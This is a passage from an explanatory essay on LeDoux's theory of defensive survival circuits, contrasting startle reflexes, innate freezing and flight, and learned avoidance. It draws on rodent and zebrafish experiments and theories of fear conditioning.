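# Reflexes, defensive reactions and learned avoidance: which of them make a survival circuit?

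## What is a survival circuit?

A survival circuit is a mechanism in the nervous system that detects a particular kind of danger or opportunity and controls responses that help the animal meet it. Joseph LeDoux set out the idea in *Rethinking the Emotional Brain* (2012) as a way to study how animals protect and maintain themselves without first settling what an emotion is. There are also survival circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, but researchers know most about defence against harm. Defence is complicated because an animal in danger may respond with a simple reflex, an innate reaction such as freezing, or a learned action, and these need not all depend on the circuit in the same way.

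Suppose a rat is in a box with two compartments. On earlier days an experimenter played a tone and followed it with a mild shock through the floor. Now the tone comes on again, loud and sudden. The rat flinches at once. Then it freezes, and while it crouches there its heart rate and blood pressure change, although no shock has arrived. Over further trials the experimenter arranges matters so that crossing to the other side stops the tone and cancels the shock, and the rat, after a good deal of freezing, comes to cross soon after the tone begins. The flinch is a startle reflex, a fast innate response that grows with the strength of the stimulus. Freezing is a defensive reaction, also innate, but slower and involving the whole body. Crossing to the safe side is something the rat had to learn. (Experimenters usually study these responses separately; the episode strings together several standard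 procedures.)

The rat came to respond to the tone through Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that one stimulus predicts another and begins to respond to the first. In the usual procedure, which LeDoux (2014) describes in *Coming to terms with fear*, a neutral stimulus, often a tone, occurs together with a noxious one, typically a mild electric shock. Afterwards the tone elicits freezing and changes in heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and stress hormones. The rat already knows how to freeze and learns to do so in response to the tone. Lights and smells also work, but animals learn some pairings more easily than others. For example, they associate a taste with stomach upset more readily than with shock.

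Crossing the box depends on instrumental learning, in which an animal learns a response because of what follows it. The rat has no inherited link between the tone and the doorway. The tone also does more than set off freezing. A tone that has preceded shock makes a rat press a bar for food less often, but it makes the rat respond more vigorously when the response is one it has learned for protection against harm. Rats will also learn a new response when the only reward is that the tone stops. LeDoux therefore describes the same stimulus as a trigger, which activates a survival circuit; an incentive, which alters the performance of learned behaviour; and a reinforcer, which supports new learning. Psychologists have long disputed what exactly an avoiding rat has learned.

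The amygdala, a group of nuclei deep in the brain, links the tone to the freezing. Signals about the tone and the shock meet in its lateral nucleus. Before training, the tone excites the cells there only weakly. When this coincides with the strong excitation from the shock, the connections carrying the tone signal grow stronger, and later the tone alone can drive the cells. Activity then passes to the central nucleus and on to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region whose ventrolateral part is needed for normal freezing. This is one of several routes. The odour of a predator, which a rat need not learn to treat as a threat, reaches a different part of the periaqueductal grey through the medial amygdala and the hypothalamus.

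### The definition and the list

LeDoux defines survival circuits as "sensory-motor integrative devices that serve specific adaptive purposes". Each circuit responds to sensory information about one kind of challenge or opportunity. A defence circuit, for example, has to react to predators and to dangerous members of the animal's own species, but not to food or a mate. Each circuit then uses this information to control behaviour and internal adjustments of the body that help to resolve the situation. The triggers may be innate or acquired through conditioning. Innate triggers for rodents include predator odours, the alarm calls of other rodents, very loud sounds and bright open spaces.

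LeDoux's list of survival circuits includes, at a minimum, those for defence, maintaining energy and nutritional supplies, fluid balance, regulating body temperature and reproduction. He expects the list to need refinement and doubts that defence has a single unified circuit. The predator-odour route already suggests that defence has more than one.

LeDoux's list deliberately differs from the usual list of basic emotions (fear, anger, happiness, sadness, disgust and surprise). It has no anger circuit because aggression serves different functions. An animal fighting off an attacker is defending itself, a male fighting a rival is competing for mates, and a predator killing prey is getting food. The list has no happiness circuit either, because the behaviour that researchers take as a sign of pleasure belongs, in this scheme, to whichever circuit deals with the food, drink or mate.

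A survival circuit is defined by its function, and the movements it produces can vary a great deal. Most mammals flee on four legs, but people run on two, bats fly and whales swim. LeDoux holds that a largely conserved defence circuit underlies all of these, with differences in the motor systems that carry out the movement. A decade later, in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) extended the point beyond vertebrates. Every organism has to defend itself, manage energy and fluids, and reproduce, and each species does so in a way that suits its body. Flies have circuits that control freezing but no amygdala, and bacteria move away from harmful chemicals although they have no neurons. Survival circuits are the particular neural arrangements by which each kind of animal meets these universal needs.

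This definition lets us ask whether a machine could have a survival circuit. If LeDoux had defined a defence circuit as a set of amygdala nuclei and their connections, machines would be ruled out by definition.

### What happens when a circuit becomes active

When the tone activates the rat's defence circuit, the rat freezes, and its body and brain also change in less visible ways. The autonomic nervous system changes heart rate and blood pressure, and the adrenal glands release hormones. The central amygdala also sends signals to cells that release noradrenaline, dopamine, serotonin and acetylcholine across wide areas of the brain. LeDoux calls the result generalised arousal. These chemicals adjust how readily other cells respond, including those of the defence circuit itself. This creates a loop in which the circuit raises arousal and arousal makes the circuit respond more readily to the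 threat.

The circuit also engages motivational systems, chiefly through the nucleus accumbens, a region in the lower part of the forebrain. These systems make the animal more likely to use learned responses relevant to the threat, such as crossing the box, and to learn new ones. If the animal has met the same situation many times, habit may replace goal-directed behaviour. Meanwhile, attention shifts to stimuli related to the danger, and memories form. Some form inside the circuit, while others, of the kind that people can later recall and report, form in the hippocampus and related areas of cortex.

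When an animal detects a threat, it stops many other activities. A tone that has preceded shock suppresses eating, and threatening odours suppress mating. Defence does not always take priority, because at some point the risk of starvation outweighs the risk of attack. LeDoux uses the term "global organismic state" for the condition in which one survival function takes over the resources of brain and body.

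LeDoux (2015), in *Feelings*, hypothesises that the circuit's activity comes first and that this state is the brain's collective response to it. Defensive responses, such as the rat's freezing, would then contribute to the state. Most theories have instead held that the threat causes a central state of fear, which in turn causes the behaviour. If LeDoux is right, a system could have the detecting and responding core of a survival circuit before, or without, the widespread mobilisation that usually follows in a mammal.

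### Why LeDoux gave up the term "fear circuit"

For years LeDoux, like most of his colleagues, called the amygdala-centred mechanism the fear system. He later described this as a mistake. Much of the confusion came from the history of the word "fear" in psychology. The behaviourists, who adopted conditioning from the physiologist Ivan Pavlov, excluded conscious experience from psychology but kept the word. Many of them used it for a relation between a dangerous stimulus and a defensive response, or for some unobserved variable connecting the two. Others meant the feeling. The psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer, who was influential in the study of avoidance, wrote that consciously experienced fear must be present as the cause of the behaviour. LeDoux wrote to several researchers in this tradition to ask what they had meant. Four replied, including Robert Rescorla and Michael Fanselow, and all said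 that they had not meant a conscious feeling.

LeDoux reported in 2022 that the "amygdala fear centre" had appeared in novels, films, self-help books and on tee-shirts, and that people introduced him at lectures as the man who had discovered how feelings of fear arise from the amygdala, which was close to the opposite of what he believed. He now uses the terms "defensive survival circuits" and "threat conditioning", and keeps "fear" for the feeling.

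LeDoux thinks the old vocabulary also did practical harm. Drug companies tested compounds for anxiety by checking whether they made rodents less timid, assuming that one circuit produces both the timid behaviour and the anxious feeling. He argues that such drugs should reduce avoidance and bodily arousal but may leave patients still feeling anxious. The poor record of new anxiety drugs fits his explanation but doesn't confirm it, because drug development fails for many reasons.

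The philosopher Andrea Scarantino (2018) accepts the distinction but not the renaming. He would use "fear" and "anger" for motive states, which may or may not involve feelings, rather than for the feelings themselves. He still finds significant similarities between LeDoux's theory and his own. Their disagreement is partly about terminology, and both usages allow for a defensive state that is not felt.

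### Why an active circuit is not a feeling

The claim that survival circuit activity and feelings can occur separately rests mainly on evidence from people, who can report what they feel. LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, collect four kinds of evidence. People's feelings of fear correlate poorly with their behaviour and bodily responses, though the correlation should be strong if one circuit produced both. When experimenters flash a threatening picture and mask it so that viewers deny having seen anything, the amygdala and the body respond, yet the viewers report no fear, even when told to look inward for it. Patients with blindsight, who cannot consciously see in part of the visual field because of damage to the visual cortex, show the same pattern. Damage to the amygdala disrupts bodily responses to threat but does not abolish the experience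 of fear.

The first of these observations is weak evidence by itself, because a single source with two noisy outputs could also produce a poor correlation. In masking and blindsight, however, the amygdala is active without reported fear, and patients with amygdala damage can still report fear. Together, these findings are good evidence that amygdala activity is neither sufficient nor always necessary for the kind of fear people can report. They are weaker evidence against a feeling that goes unreported, or one that arises in some other structure below the cortex. For example, the periaqueductal grey, which some researchers also regard as a source of felt fear, may be intact in a person whose amygdala is damaged.

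LeDoux and Brown explain what a feeling needs beyond a survival circuit with a version of the higher-order theory of consciousness, on which a state becomes conscious only when the brain forms a further representation of it. When someone sees a snake at their feet, information about it travels along two paths. One leads to the defensive survival circuit, which starts the bodily response. The other leads through the visual cortex and memory to the cortical networks for attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it), where the brain forms a nonconscious representation of the snake and what snakes can do. A further representation of this first one makes the person aware that something dangerous is present, and for the person to feel fear, it must also include the person as the one in danger. Arousal and feedback from the body also reach these networks and give the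 experience its emotional character. The theory predicts that damage to a survival circuit will weaken fear without eliminating it, which is consistent with the evidence from the patients with amygdala damage.

LeDoux also compares fear to a soup. Salt, garlic and water exist whether or not anyone makes soup, and they become soup ingredients only when used in one. Similarly, arousal, bodily feedback and the other products of an active defence circuit are not emotional in themselves. They become part of fear when they combine in working memory with the perceived threat and memories of what it means. The ingredients can vary, since people can also fear failure or their eventual death, and such fears may start from thought rather than from a threat in front of them. The lack of an active survival circuit would therefore not prove the lack of fear, at least in a creature capable of that kind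 of thought.

The main opposition comes from followers of Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who held that circuits below the cortex generate raw feelings in all mammals. A 2017 commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self* argues that LeDoux and Brown go too far in refusing to call an experience an emotion unless it includes an abstract representation of the self. *Affect before diagnosis*, which defends Panksepp's framework for use in psychiatry, accepts that nobody can show empirically that these states are felt, and notes that LeDoux and Brown agree that the circuits drive behaviour. A review of LeDoux's book *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human* raises a difficulty for his side too, asking why consciousness should be anything more than further cognition if it is only the re-representation of mental contents.

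LeDoux's argument is about brains, and applying it to machines is a further inference. If it does apply, a machine with a survival circuit would have at most one ingredient of fear. It would still lack a representation of the circuit's activity and of itself as the thing in danger, and if the reviewer's doubt is sound, even those might not be enough for fear. Panksepp gives the circuit a larger role, but his evidence comes from mammalian brains and does not show that a device with the same function would feel anything. An engineer could therefore establish that a system contains a defensive survival circuit without establishing whether it has feelings.

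It is hard to say whether the system contains a survival circuit, because the definition requires detection and control without specifying how much control, or over what. The rat's startle needs no conditioning, though a learned warning can make it stronger. Freezing is closest to what LeDoux means by a response that the circuit controls, but his summary describes even innate responses as only a potential consequence of activation. Crossing to the safe side is a learned response that the circuit motivates and helps to reinforce. It is unclear which of these kinds of response a component must produce, or at least support, to qualify as a survival circuit.

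## How do reflexes, defensive reactions and actions differ?

The rat had to learn to cross to the safe side, but not to flinch or freeze. The three behaviours also differ in what controls them once the tone is playing. In 2018 LeDoux and the computational neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw sorted mammals' defensive behaviour into six categories. Their main distinction is between elicited behaviour, which a stimulus sets off, and emitted behaviour, which an animal produces because it expects some outcome.

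| Category | Elicited or emitted | Innate or learned | Goal-directed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Elicited | Innate | No | Startle |
| Fixed reaction pattern | Elicited | Innate | No | Freezing |
| Habit | Elicited | Learned | No | Avoidance that persists with no evidence that stopping would bring harm |
| Action–outcome behaviour | Emitted | Learned from what followed the action before | Yes | Avoidance based on a history of harm |
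| Implicit deliberation | Emitted | Worked out from learned knowledge | Yes | Avoiding a possible harm by anticipating it nonconsciously |
| Explicit deliberation | Emitted | Worked out from learned knowledge | Yes | A conscious feeling of fear that motivates a plan to escape or avoid harm |

LeDoux and Daw call defensive reactions such as freezing or flight "fixed reaction patterns". Ethologists traditionally call these fixed action patterns, but LeDoux and Daw reserve "action" for behaviour that an animal emits.

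A goal-directed action depends on what the animal expects it to bring about and on how much the animal currently values that outcome. A habit was first learned because of its outcome, but a stimulus now triggers it regardless of what the outcome is worth, as when someone keeps washing hands that are already clean. Actions and habits can look the same, so experimenters change the outcome and see whether the response changes.

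The goal-directed categories differ in how the animal comes to expect the outcome. In the simplest case, it has done the same thing before and learned what followed. In deliberation, it works out the outcome from other knowledge, such as a mental map. LeDoux and Daw give the example of someone who has escaped danger by running, is now trapped on a riverbank, and chooses to swim. They think much deliberation is nonconscious, in people as well as in other animals. Conscious and nonconscious deliberation are hard to tell apart even in people, who can report their reasons. A walker who sees menacing strangers ahead on a dark street, feels afraid and takes another route appears to deliberate consciously, but LeDoux and Daw allow that the walker may have chosen the route nonconsciously and found the reason afterwards.

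LeDoux and Daw class habits as reactions because a stimulus elicits them. In *The Neural Foundations of Reaction and Action in Aversive Motivation*, a 2015 chapter that LeDoux co-wrote, Campese, Sears and colleagues had instead divided responses into reflexes, reactions, actions and habits. They kept habits separate from reactions because the response in a habit is learned, even though a stimulus triggers both. The two classifications agree on the facts, but the first groups responses by what controls them now, while the second also considers their origin. A definition that requires a survival circuit to control "reactions" therefore includes habits under the first classification and excludes them under the second. In what follows, a defensive reaction is always innate.

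### Startle

A sudden sound above about 80 decibels makes a mammal flinch. *Prepulse Inhibition of the Auditory Startle Reflex Assessment* (Gómez-Nieto, Hormigo and López, 2020) traces the signal through the rat, the animal in which researchers have fully described the basic circuit. Hair cells in the inner ear pick up the sound and excite the auditory nerve, which excites the cochlear root neurons, the first relay in the brainstem. These neurons fire about 2.2 milliseconds after the sound. Their fibres run to giant neurons in the pontine reticular nucleus, also in the brainstem, on both sides of the brain. The giant neurons fire at about 5.2 milliseconds and excite the motor neurons that drive the muscles. Muscle activity appears in the neck after 6 milliseconds and in the hind legs after 8.

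This route does not pass through the amygdala. Nobody has traced the human circuit, but infants born without most of the brain above the brainstem also startle, which suggests that the brainstem is enough to produce the startle in people too.

LeDoux and Daw say the startle flinch protects the neck and back, which a mammal cannot see. The muscles there shorten and stiffen, which exposes less of the body to a predator and makes it harder to pierce. Most reflexes, such as blinking at a puff of air, involve far fewer muscles. Startle still counts as a reflex because it has a very short neural pathway and one stereotyped pattern of movement, which gets stronger with louder sounds, up to a limit.

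### Freezing

A freezing rat holds still in a crouch by contracting muscles throughout its body. Campese and colleagues point out that this takes energy, and that the autonomic nervous system adjusts the internal organs to supply it. A stretch reflex needs only one level of the spinal cord, whereas freezing needs the brain to coordinate posture and metabolism for as long as it lasts.

The tone makes the rat freeze through a pathway from the lateral and central amygdala to the periaqueductal grey. *Freeze for action* (2017) reviews the evidence on the later stages of this pathway. Stimulating the central nucleus of the amygdala makes a rodent freeze, slows its heart and widens its pupils, and damaging it blocks both the freezing and the bodily changes. Within the periaqueductal grey, damage to the ventrolateral part disrupts freezing, while damage to the dorsal or dorsolateral part does not.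 Activating the dorsolateral part produces sudden, undirected bursts of fight or flight.

These experiments show that each structure matters, but they do not prove that the signal passes from one to the next in a simple series. Evidence for the complete chain was still scant and disputed when *Disynaptic specificity of serial information flow for conditioned fear* (2023) tested it. Signals about innate threats also take other routes. According to LeDoux and Daw, the sight or sound of a predator reaches the periaqueductal grey through the lateral and accessory basal nuclei of the amygdala and then the hypothalamus. In *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* (2019), Evans, Stempel and colleagues describe a shorter path in mice, from the eye to the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that detects approaching objects, and then directly to the periaqueductal grey. They conclude that responses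 to innate threats do not necessarily rely on the amygdala.

Startle and defensive reactions differ most clearly in speed. Mice that flee from a dark shape overhead take about 200 milliseconds to start, at least twenty times as long as a rat takes to startle, and a mouse may then freeze for many seconds after a startle would have ended. Defensive reactions also tend to coordinate more of the body, although some that LeDoux and Daw include, such as facial expressions and calls, use only a few muscles.

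Reflexes and defensive reactions differ less clearly in how closely they follow the strength of the stimulus. LeDoux and Daw write that reactions follow it less directly than reflexes do, and that may be true of freezing. But Evans and colleagues report that mice run faster when the threatening shape stands out more from its background. Flight has an all-or-none start, which occurs only when activity in the superior colliculus reaches a threshold. Above that threshold, stronger activity there makes cells in the dorsal periaqueductal grey fire faster, and their firing closely tracks the speed of the escape.

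Context makes a reflex such as startle larger or smaller. It can do the same to a defensive reaction, and it can also change which reaction occurs, so that the same threat makes an animal freeze in one place and flee in another.

### What learning adds to an innate response

A light normally has little effect on a rat's startle. In fear-potentiated startle, an experimenter pairs the light with a shock several times and later plays a loud noise, sometimes with the light on and sometimes with it off. The rat flinches harder when the light is on because the light can now activate the central amygdala, which sends signals to the pontine reticular nucleus and raises the startle circuit's output there. After the same learning, the light triggers freezing on its own, but it only strengthens the flinch, which the noise still triggers.

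Other reflexes can acquire a new trigger. After enough pairings of a tone with a puff of air to the eye, the tone alone closes the eyelid. As with freezing, the response itself is not learned. Campese and colleagues note that some researchers therefore prefer to call the response "conditional", meaning that it depends on the stimulus, because "conditioned" suggests that training produced it. The usual control for this kind of learning is a group of rats that receive the same tones and shocks but never together. These rats hardly freeze to the tone, so the shocks alone cannot explain the freezing seen after paired training.

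Some innate triggers persist in animals that have never experienced the danger. Campese and colleagues describe an experiment on two strains of deer mice that had lived outside their natural habitat for two generations. When the mice faced the predator from their ancestral habitat, they still responded in ways suited to it, and they fared better than mice facing a predator their ancestors had not known.

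Startle changes for other reasons as well. It weakens when the same noise keeps coming, and a stimulus that predicts a reward reduces it. A faint sound shortly before the loud one also reduces it, an effect that researchers call prepulse inhibition and express as a percentage:

inhibition = 100 − 100 × (startle with the faint sound first ÷ startle to the loud sound alone)

If the loud sound alone produces a startle of 50 units and the faint sound reduces it to 20, the inhibition is 60 per cent. In animals, this inhibition occurs when the faint sound comes about 20 to 500 milliseconds before the loud one. It appears on the first trial, so conditioning cannot cause it. So a reflex can depend on what the animal has learned and on what it heard a moment ago.

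The amygdala-centred defence circuit makes the animal freeze in response to the tone, but it only adjusts the startle reflex, which the brainstem can produce without it. A startle reflex alone is therefore not evidence that an animal has the rest of the defence circuit.

### How close the danger is

Michael Fanselow and Laurie Lester proposed that whether an animal freezes, flees or fights depends on the imminence of the threat, meaning how near the animal is to being caught. Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues (2015) describe the theory's four stages in *The ecology of human fear*. In the first, the animal is safe in its nest. It enters the pre-encounter stage when it goes out to feed, where there may be predators but it has detected none. The post-encounter stage begins when it detects a predator that has not yet attacked, and the last stage, "circa-strike", begins when the predator comes after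 it.

Behaviour differs at each stage. *Anxiety, fear, panic* (2022) reports that before any encounter, rodents explore cautiously, stretch forward to investigate, and eat larger meals while spending less time foraging. When they detect a predator, they typically freeze, which makes them harder to notice. When the predator reaches them, they run, jump or fight, since staying still no longer hides them. A rat in a box far from a cat freezes, or flees if there is a way out. If the box is moved nearer, the rat suddenly flees or attacks. The 2022 review *Adaptation of Threat Responses Within the Negative Valence Framework* reports that different but interacting neural circuits serve these stages, which supports LeDoux's doubt that defence has one unified circuit.

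Imminence depends on time as well as distance. A prey animal also responds to how long a predator would need to reach it, according to *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals* (2025), and *When Silence Breaks* (2025) notes that prey flee at a greater distance when a predator approaches fast. Earlier experience also affects defensive behaviour. In the experiments of *Anxiety, fear, panic*, mice that had been through one bout of stress (ten unsignalled shocks) later behaved differently at all three stages of danger: they moved more slowly in an open space, froze more after a single new shock, and reacted more violently to a burst of noise.

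The time before an encounter is when planning can do most good. Mobbs and colleagues use a formula from the ecologists Steven Lima and Lawrence Dill for the probability that a predator kills an animal over some period:

P = 1 − exp(−αdT)

Here α is the rate at which the animal meets predators, d is the probability that it dies in an encounter, and T is the time it spends at risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that an animal forages for ten hours, meets a predator once in twenty hours on average, and dies in one encounter out of five. Then αdT is 0.05 × 0.2 × 10, or 0.1, and the risk is about 9.5 per cent. Halving d, by freezing or escaping more effectively, lowers the risk to about 4.9 per cent, and so does halving T. But an animal can shorten its trips, or choose a route with fewer predators, while nothing is chasing it. LeDoux and Daw likewise regard slow deliberation as best suited to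 prevention, when the animal is fairly safe.

An animal has little time to plan when a predator is close. Fanselow (2018) goes further, holding that fear fills consciousness and "prevents flexible behaviors", so that only responses selected by evolution remain. *Conditional and unconditional components of aversively motivated freezing, flight and darting* (2022) likewise treats fear as limiting an animal to the innate defences of its species. LeDoux would not give the conscious feeling this role, but in his scheme, too, innate reactions govern behaviour when a threat is immediate. If these views are right, flexibility should disappear as the threat gets closer.

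### Barrett and Finlay's objection

Barrett and Finlay (2018), in *Concepts, goals and the control of survival-related behaviors*, reject any scale that runs from fixed reflexes to flexible actions, including those of Fanselow and of LeDoux and Daw. They argue that every defensive response is a purposeful movement fitted to the situation, even one that starts within milliseconds. They offer this as a friendly amendment to the theory of survival circuits, but it would remove the main distinction in the table.

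Barrett and Finlay begin with the laboratory, where a rat in a bare box has nowhere to hide, no companions to warn it and no obvious response to a threat such as a loud noise or a shock. In the wild, its response would also depend on hunger, pregnancy, parasites, the kind of predator and even the height of the grass. Experimenters remove this variety on purpose, and Barrett and Finlay think the experimenters then mistake the resulting uniformity for a property of the animal. Behaviour that falls into neat categories in the box might not do so in the wild.

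Their main example is the larval zebrafish, which is about five millimetres long and has almost no experience. When something looms towards it, the fish can bend into a C shape and flip away in under 24 milliseconds. A pair of large brainstem cells, the Mauthner neurons, combines the sensory information and drives this movement. Predators would learn to anticipate the fish if it always escaped the same way. Given another 50 milliseconds, the Mauthner neurons gradually stop contributing to the computation and the fish escapes in a less predictable direction. With up to 200 milliseconds, it can take hiding places into account, and the computation involves the whole brain.

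This case shows how much a very simple vertebrate can vary its escape, but it also partly supports LeDoux and Daw. The fastest response depends on particular cells and uses the least information, while the slower ones involve more of the brain and respond to more of the surroundings. Barrett and Finlay warn against confusing duration with control, and a quick movement can be well adapted. But in their own example, the available time limits what the fish can take into account after the threat appears, so anything else that shapes the fastest escape must act beforehand.

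Context can affect even the fastest escapes. Evans and colleagues report that fish and frogs in open water turn at an angle that depends on the direction of the threat, but near a wall they turn away from the wall, even if this takes them towards the threat. In crayfish, low social rank makes the neurons for the fastest tail-flip less excitable during encounters with other crayfish. Context can therefore change the direction and type of an escape as well as its strength, so the contrast above between startle and defensive reactions does not hold for every rapid response.

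Barrett and Finlay also argue that, because of how nervous systems produce movement, it is a mistake to look for one dedicated circuit behind each defensive behaviour. A running animal has to allow for the slope, the surface, obstacles and its own tiredness. No stored pattern of muscle contractions would work everywhere, so the brain and spinal cord assemble a suitable one each time, using populations of cells from the cortex downwards. Many different assemblies can produce the same act.

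This argument applies to defence only if defensive behaviour resembles other purposeful movement. Barrett and Finlay mostly state this as a condition, and LeDoux and Daw would deny it for reflexes and reactions. Differences in muscle contractions also don't establish that the animal's decision differs. A rat on a slope needs different contractions to hold its crouch, but it is still freezing, and damage to one part of the periaqueductal grey still disrupts its freezing. Barrett and Finlay are cautious about startle, and say only that the most basic reflexes may not be entirely under the influence of intentions to move, but are not entirely free of it either. Fear-potentiated startle and prepulse inhibition fit that description, but so does LeDoux and Daw's view that learning modulates an innate reflex.

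### Mice that remember their shelter

Flight is a harder case for the taxonomy because LeDoux and Daw give it as an example of a fixed reaction. Vale, Evans and Branco (2017), in *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, put mice in a circular arena with twenty holes around the edge, one of which led to an underground shelter. The mice had seven minutes to explore and found the shelter by themselves. Then a dark spot expanded overhead, a sight that mice flee from without training.

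The mice ran to the shelter in nearly straight lines, even towards the threatening spot when it appeared between them and the shelter. They first turned their heads towards the shelter, going the shorter way round in 91.5 per cent of trials, so they had apparently chosen their destination before they began to move. A frightening sound gave similar results. It made the mice flee every time they were outside the shelter, but in only 6 per cent of trials when they were inside, where it was almost as loud.

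The mice were running to the shelter from memory, not towards something they could see or smell, and a single visit of as little as 18 seconds was enough to form that memory. To test this, Vale and colleagues waited until a mouse was in the middle of the arena and rotated the outer ring, together with the holes and the nearby landmarks. The mice ran to where the shelter had been. In another test, the experimenters removed a shelter from the centre of the arena. At the next threat, the mice ran to the empty centre, which mice normally avoid, and stopped there for two and a half seconds on average.

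Vale and colleagues then moved the shelter to the opposite side of the arena. Once the mice had visited it there, four out of nine fled to the new place at the first threat. Of the five that went to the old place, four ran straight on to the new one. In a separate test, the experimenters closed the shelter hole and gave the mice time to discover this. When a slowly expanding spot appeared overhead, the mice froze in 95 per cent of trials and fled in 5 per cent. Five minutes after the hole reopened, they fled to it again. The threat was the same throughout, and the mice's response depended on what they knew about the arena.

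These results rule out a simple link between seeing the spot and running away from it. They are also evidence against the idea that an animal under immediate threat cannot behave flexibly, since the mice chose a destination within a fraction of a second. Vale and colleagues suggest that instinctive escape may be model-based, meaning that the animal uses an internal model of its surroundings to predict where an action will lead.

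It is less certain whether the flight is fully goal-directed in LeDoux and Daw's sense. A mouse that runs to a new place after the shelter has moved may be weighing the expected safety of that place, or it may just have replaced one stored location with another. The fact that mice stopped at the empty centre suggests that a flight, once under way, ends at the remembered position whether or not the mouse is safe there. Evans and colleagues suggest that an animal may do much of the relevant computation while exploring, so that it only has to use the results when a threat appears. This would explain both the flexibility and the speed of the flight.

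Claudi, Campagner and Branco (2022), in *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, gave mice a choice of routes to a shelter. When the mice met their first threat, after about ten minutes in a new environment, they already preferred routes that were short and led off at a small angle from the direction of the shelter. They could not have learned this preference by trying out escapes. Claudi and colleagues conclude that mice have an innate rule for choosing between routes. To use the rule, each mouse still has to learn the layout of its environment.

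### What remains of "hard-wired"

"Hard-wired" can describe a response's trigger, its movement, or everything about it, and the experiments support these claims to different degrees. A mouse does not have to learn that a dark shape growing overhead is dangerous, or how to run or freeze. It does have to learn where the shelter is, and this knowledge determines whether it runs and where. *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* (2022) points out that animals can also learn over time that a threatening stimulus is harmless, so even an innate trigger can lose its effect. Vale and colleagues still say that instinctive defence relies on innate links between stimulus and response, but they reject the inference that an innate response has to be inflexible.

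LeDoux and Daw's best reply is to treat their categories as kinds of control, several of which can act on the same behaviour. An innate trigger starts the mouse's flight, and spatial memory directs it. Their scheme already covers this use of spatial memory, because they give planning new routes through space as an example of nonconscious deliberation. The experiments on the periaqueductal grey suggest the same division, since directly stimulating its dorsolateral part produces flight without a direction. The direction presumably comes from elsewhere. Many areas of the cortex send signals to the midbrain defence network, but Evans and colleagues say nobody yet knows which areas convey the shelter's location.

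If flight can combine two kinds of control, it no longer belongs in a single row of the table, and an observer who sees an animal run from danger cannot conclude that the reaction is fixed. "Fixed" then describes flight poorly, though it still fits the basic pattern of startle. The problem is probably worse outside the laboratory. Vale and colleagues used simple arenas, in which a mouse could run straight to its hole, whereas animals in the wild often stop and start several times on the way to safety, as *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape* (2024) notes.

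The mice also only had to learn where the shelter was and whether it was open, because they already knew how to run and freeze. A rat that presses a lever to prevent a shock, however, has to learn a response that is not one of its species' innate defences, and has to learn it while the warning signal is making it freeze.

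## How do animals learn to avoid harm?

A hungry rat that gets food by pressing a lever has an obvious reason to press it again, but the rat in the two-compartment box has a less obvious reason to keep crossing. It avoids the shock if it crosses in time, but it also gets no shock while it sleeps or grooms in its home cage. *Safety out of control*, a paper on dopamine and defence, explains that this troubled early learning theorists. Harm is normally absent, so it was unclear how its absence could strengthen one particular response.

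Psychologists missed the puzzle at first because they took avoidance for a Pavlovian reflex. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* traces the avoidance procedure to Vladimir Bekhterev, a rival of Pavlov. In the human version, a person rested one hand on two electrodes, with one under the palm and the other under a finger. A bell rang two seconds before a mild shock, and lifting the finger broke the circuit. At first people lifted the finger when the shock came, but within a few trials they began to lift it at the bell. John Watson, the founder of behaviourism, adopted the method after having trouble demonstrating conditioned salivation in people.

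To these researchers, the lifted finger looked like a dog's salivation at the sound of a metronome. However, Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) point out in *Avoidance learning* that Pavlov's dog got its food whether or not it salivated, whereas a person who lifted the finger in time got no shock. The response had a consequence, which suggested instrumental learning. But a behaviourist could not say that people lifted the finger because it prevented the shock, since that would explain their behaviour by an event that had not happened.

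### Mowrer and Miller's answer

In the 1940s Mowrer proposed that an animal's fear falls when it avoids a shock. His two-factor theory combines Pavlovian and instrumental learning, and the signalled avoidance task shows how they fit together. At first the rat only freezes at the tone. The shock makes it run, and it learns that running to the other side ends both tone and shock. Later it crosses during the tone, which stops the tone and prevents the shock.

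According to Mowrer, pairing the tone with the shock makes the rat fear the tone. When the rat crosses, the tone stops and the fear subsides, and this relief reinforces the crossing. In his account, the rat is escaping the tone, and missing the shock is only a by-product. Wong, Wirth and Pittig (2022), in *Avoidance of learnt fear*, call a response that ends the warning signal "escape" and reserve "avoidance" for a response that prevents the harm without ending a signal already present. In the experiments that inspired Mowrer, the same response usually turned off the signal and cancelled the shock, so the experiments could not show which effect reinforced the response.

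The psychologist Neal Miller, like Mowrer, explained avoidance by fear reduction, but he thought all the learning involved depended on a reduction in some drive. Mowrer thought the animal learned to fear the tone simply because the tone and the shock occurred together.

*Fear conditioning and extinction as a function of escape* describes Miller's best-known experiment, from 1948. He gave rats shocks in a white compartment and let them escape into a black one. The rats kept running after he stopped the shocks. He then made them turn a wheel to open the door out of the white compartment, and they learned to do this without further shocks. Miller concluded that learned fear can motivate an animal to learn a new response, just as hunger can.

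The choice of colours weakens this conclusion, because rats prefer dark places anyway. *Fear conditioning and extinction as a function of escape* compared rats that escaped from white to black with rats that escaped from black to white. After the shocks stopped, the white-to-black rats ran sooner and took nearly twice as many trials to stop running. An unlearned dislike of the white compartment probably helped drive Miller's rats.

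Later experiments controlled for this by using a tone. Christopher Cain and LeDoux found in 2007 that rats do not learn a response that turns off a tone if the tone has never been paired with the shock. Amorapanth, LeDoux and Nader had reported in 2000 that damage to the lateral amygdala before training also prevents this learning. So the end of a tone can reinforce a response, but only if the animal has first learned to treat the tone as a threat. These results don't show that all avoidance depends on ending a warning signal.

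### Avoidance after the shocks stop

In 1953, Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne published a result that is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear drives avoidance. They trained dogs to jump a barrier at a signal that had preceded shock. When they turned the shock off for good and kept presenting the signal, the dogs went on jumping. Fear of a signal normally fades when the signal keeps occurring without the shock, a process called extinction. If fear drove the jumping, the dogs should have stopped once they were no longer afraid.

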